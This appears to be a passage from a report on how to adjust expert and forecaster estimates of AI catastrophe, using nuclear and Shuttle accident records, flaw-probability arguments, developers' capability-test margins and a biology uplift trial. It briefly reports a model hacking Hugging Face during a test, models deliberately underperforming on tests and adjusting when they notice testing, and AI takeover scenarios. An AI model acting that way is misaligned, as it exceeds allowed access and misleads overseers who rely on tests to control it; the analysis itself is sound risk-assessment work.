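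One part of the superforecasters' estimate, the speed of AI progress, can be checked, however. Their figure for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to above 1.5 percent, when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, they gave this only a 13 percent chance. Someone who now thinks it 90 percent likely, but accepts their other judgements, would get an extinction risk of roughly 1.4 percent, about half the experts' figure. The calculation is rough because group medians don't combine exactly, but it shows that part of the disagreement was about the speed of progress, which superforecasters had underestimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has since answered similar questions about large catastrophes under specific scenarios for AI progress, as the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. This makes it easier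 to separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous that progress would be.

Some of the most prominent recent estimates come from people close to the leading AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that he considered current models low-risk. In November Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.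 EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimate for three years in which the companies do nothing, which is equivalent to about 21 percent a year.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
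| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Worried group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |

The rows describe different events. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but that is still a broader event than extinction. A looser definition produces higher numbers. In a June 2026 study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. An analyst has to know which event and period an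 estimate covers before correcting it.

### Who gives estimates, and what they stand to gain

Who joined the tournament and who dropped out could both have pushed the estimates too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to spend months discussing them. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat AI as a leading threat, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Readers cite these figures in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If sceptical experts were more likely to leave, those who remained would look more worried than their field.

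The format of the question also affects the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage. Perhaps people asked for a percentage treat 1 percent as the smallest reasonable answer. One of the institute's staff expected a much smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views. But if asking for a percentage made the experts' 3 percent estimate even ten times higher than it would otherwise have been, that would explain the whole gap between them and the superforecasters.

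AI companies may also benefit from talk of extinction, because it makes their products sound powerful. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Shendruk argues that estimates of extinction risk are not based on data and distract from what the industry is doing now.

Other incentives push estimates down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but express fear in private. Nobody can check those conversations, but it would be unsurprising if people with jobs and shares in a company understated its dangers. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1 percent is also unlikely to be embarrassed, because if he is wrong there may be nobody left to point it out. One who says 10 percent looks more foolish with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

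Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only observe a history in which they survived. Capable AI has also existed for almost none of that history.

The adjustments made by Fildes and colleagues' sales planners helped most when they went against the planners' own optimism, which gives a rough guide to whom to trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, who sits on the board that oversees a leading AI developer, wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. That is against the company's commercial interest, which makes his estimate harder to dismiss as marketing. But he has also spent his career on AI safety, and a high estimate makes that work look more important. These arguments can change how much weight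 a reader gives each estimate, but they don't yield a percentage to add or subtract.

### Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

The nearest substitute for a record of AI catastrophes is the record of other rare technical disasters, where the odds engineers gave in advance can be compared with later accident counts.

In 1975 a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the *Reactor Safety Study* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Too few serious accidents had happened to estimate their rate by counting them, so the team listed sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump, and combined the failure rates of the parts. It estimated one core melt in every 20,000 years of reactor operation.

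Four years later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied at most a 2.5 percent chance of a core melt by then. They have since reached roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total without another one. The study's figure implies about a 22 percent chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, so the American record alone can't show that the estimate was wrong.

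The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate would imply one core melt. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted five cores. If the rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 percent. The estimate was probably several times too low for the world, though Rasmussen's team had studied only two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different.

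A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis had already told the commission in 1978 that the stated uncertainty range for the core-melt figure was certainly too narrow, though the group couldn't say whether the figure itself was too high or too low.

The official odds for the Space Shuttle were much further off. After the *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The fleet flew 135 times and lost two Shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

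Feynman also described a forecast based on a class of past cases. The launch range's safety officer had found that 121 of almost 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. Allowing for problems in early flights, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 reasonable for mature rockets, and a rate below 1 in 100 possible with special care. Each Shuttle flight used two solid-fuel rockets, and one of the 270 flown failed.

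| Estimate | Predicted rate | Record | Record divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 3 accidents in about 20,000 | 3 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | About 1,500 |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 | 1.5 |
| Mature solid rockets as a class | 1 in 50 rockets | 1 in 270 | 0.2 |

Each row has only one to three accidents, so the ratios are very uncertain, but they still differ far too much to give a standard correction. Multiplying the engineers' figure by the managers' error would imply more than one loss per flight. The cases are also a biased sample, because a disaster leads people to examine the odds estimated beforehand, while few people investigate a danger that turned out smaller than feared.

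Even a consistent ratio might not apply to AI. Engineers can count flights and reactor-years, and they have failure rates for valves and pumps. A forecast of AI takeover depends on systems that nobody has built yet, and the risk may change with each new model, so there is no fixed rate to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* accident, treats this as a difference of degree, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either and decision makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement. The paper is right that a lack of data doesn't excuse ignoring a warning, but this doesn't help an analyst choose between 0.38 and 3 percent.

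Insiders' interests also differ. NASA's managers wanted to keep flying and gave very low odds of disaster. Some of the highest estimates of AI risk come from people who work for, or help oversee, the companies that build AI. An analyst who raised every insider's estimate because of the NASA case might be correcting an error that isn't there.

Near misses could eventually provide better evidence. American nuclear regulators have long assessed how close lesser incidents came to core damage. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Analysts could log such incidents in the same way, but scoring them would require an agreed account of how a hack might lead to a takeover, and the two camps disagree about that.

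### The chance that the calculation is wrong

There is one correction that needs no record of past catastrophes, though it works mainly on very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

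Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of disaster from a flawed argument. The reader's estimate is therefore about 1,000 times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

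Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. They also examined a safety argument of about 30 steps for a particle accelerator in New York. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning and fixed it, and the estimated risk remained tiny.

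The effect is most extreme for the smallest numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a law paper, describes a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later accelerator was below 1 in 10⁴⁰. It objects, as Ord and colleagues do, that nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small. The figure therefore adds almost nothing to the final estimate.

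For AI, the argument matters most for short-term forecasts. The 2022 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If there was a 1 percent chance that their reasoning was badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance of extinction in that case, the estimate rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. The same adjustment barely changes an estimate of 10 percent, which falls to 9.9 percent. Ord and colleagues note that doubt should also reduce estimates close to certainty, so someone who says that AI will almost surely kill everyone should lower that figure.

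One objection is that any argument could be flawed, so the method would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two unknown risks cancel. That reply doesn't settle the case of AI, since people have proposed ways that building it could cause a catastrophe and ways that it could prevent one. A more practical response is to look for independent arguments. If two unrelated safety arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1 in 10,000.

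The formula's weakness is that both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are guesses. It can show that a tiny risk estimate is too confident, but the size of the correction still comes from case-by-case judgement.

### Safety margins in tests of AI models

AI developers already apply something like a blanket uplift to tests of what their models can do. Their safety policies name dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger protections before a model reaches them. Developers assume that a test may understate a model's ability, because testers have limited time to bring it out, and that the model will improve before the next test. They therefore act at a lower score than the one they consider dangerous.

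Suppose a company decides that a model able to do 40-hour software tasks would need stronger protections, and it tests its models every six months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 135 days, it will grow about 2.5 times between tests, and better tools might double it again. That would be about a fivefold increase, so the company should act when a test shows that a model can do 8-hour tasks.

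Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, aimed for a buffer of about six times in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The company planned to test at every fourfold increase, so a model could use up a factor of four between tests, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for anything the testers had missed. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with a case-by-case correction, in which staff forecast whether further training and better testing would change the result before the next round. Maxwell reports that Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research on its own to be low in its August 2026 safety report, but with less confidence than before.

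The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "alert thresholds" to warn the company when a model may reach a dangerous level before its next test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has no numerical margin, but the company has taken precautions in particular cases when it was uncertain about the danger. In July 2025, for example, it applied its stronger biological protections to an AI agent without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

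The most general rule is in the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which all three companies signed. Signatories must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements, protections that might fail, and abilities the tests failed to bring out. The code lets each company choose the size of the margin, but it mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider, which is also the principle behind the UK's transport uplifts.

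Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques applied to a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser. Most improved test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. A sixfold buffer would cover one typical technique but not two together, and a remaining factor of 1.5 would cover hardly any.

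Unlike extinction forecasts, these tests can be checked against later results. A developer could compare what its testers found at release with what the best users achieved with the same model a year later. Twenty comparisons would give a first estimate of the average shortfall and its spread. No developer seems to have published a record of these comparisons, so the margins rest mostly on judgement.

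A margin also can't correct for a model that deliberately does badly on tests, because its true ability could be any distance above its score. Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that AI systems can notice when somebody is testing them and already adjust to what they think the tester wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

### A biology trial where AI help made little difference

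Tests can also overstate danger, because a model that answers questions well may not help a person do something difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet plus AI models, and had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus.

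Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (almost 7 percent). This suggests that a company that treated high biology scores as proof of danger would have overestimated how much those models helped beginners.

But so few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in four. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

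The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much a 2026 model would help a trained biologist. Still, it gives direct evidence of what people do with AI in a laboratory, which a benchmark can't. It suggests that developers should separately measure the gap between a model's test score and its best performance, and the gap between its best performance and what a person can achieve with it. Developers should add a margin for the first gap, though the second may offset part of it.

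### What each mistake costs

A developer that underestimates danger may contribute to an irreversible disaster, whereas an overestimate delays a useful product. A government can find more money when a P80 budget runs out, but there is no similar remedy for human extinction.

A delay that would prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile when the probability of the catastrophe exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the cost of an unnecessary delay and L is the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose a six-month delay costs $5 billion and the catastrophe would kill a million people, whose lives an appraiser values at $10 million each, or $10 trillion in total. The threshold is then 0.05 percent. If the delay would prevent only a tenth of such catastrophes, the threshold rises to about 0.5 percent. Two experts who put a model's risk at 3 and 20 percent would agree to wait at either threshold, even though their estimates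 differ by a factor of almost seven.

The same reasoning can help choose between a margin and expert review. If ten of 100 new models were dangerous, a wide margin might catch nine of them but also hold back 30 safe models, while a panel of experts studying each model might catch only seven but hold back just ten safe ones. The margin would have two fewer misses and 20 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is probably far higher for a model that might help cause a pandemic, but the panel would do better for a model that might write somewhat better spam.

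Besides losing sales, a false alarm can delay a model that might have helped doctors or scientists, and C should include that loss. If a margin flags almost every new model, staff may also stop taking the flags seriously, and the company still needs experts to decide which models to hold back.

The company making the decision also bears only part of the loss. In the earlier example, a company that counted only its own value, say $100 billion, would delay only if the risk exceeded 4.8 percent, about 95 times the public's threshold. So even a company with unbiased tests and honest experts would tend to set its margin too low, unless a regulator set the margin or made the company pay for the harm.
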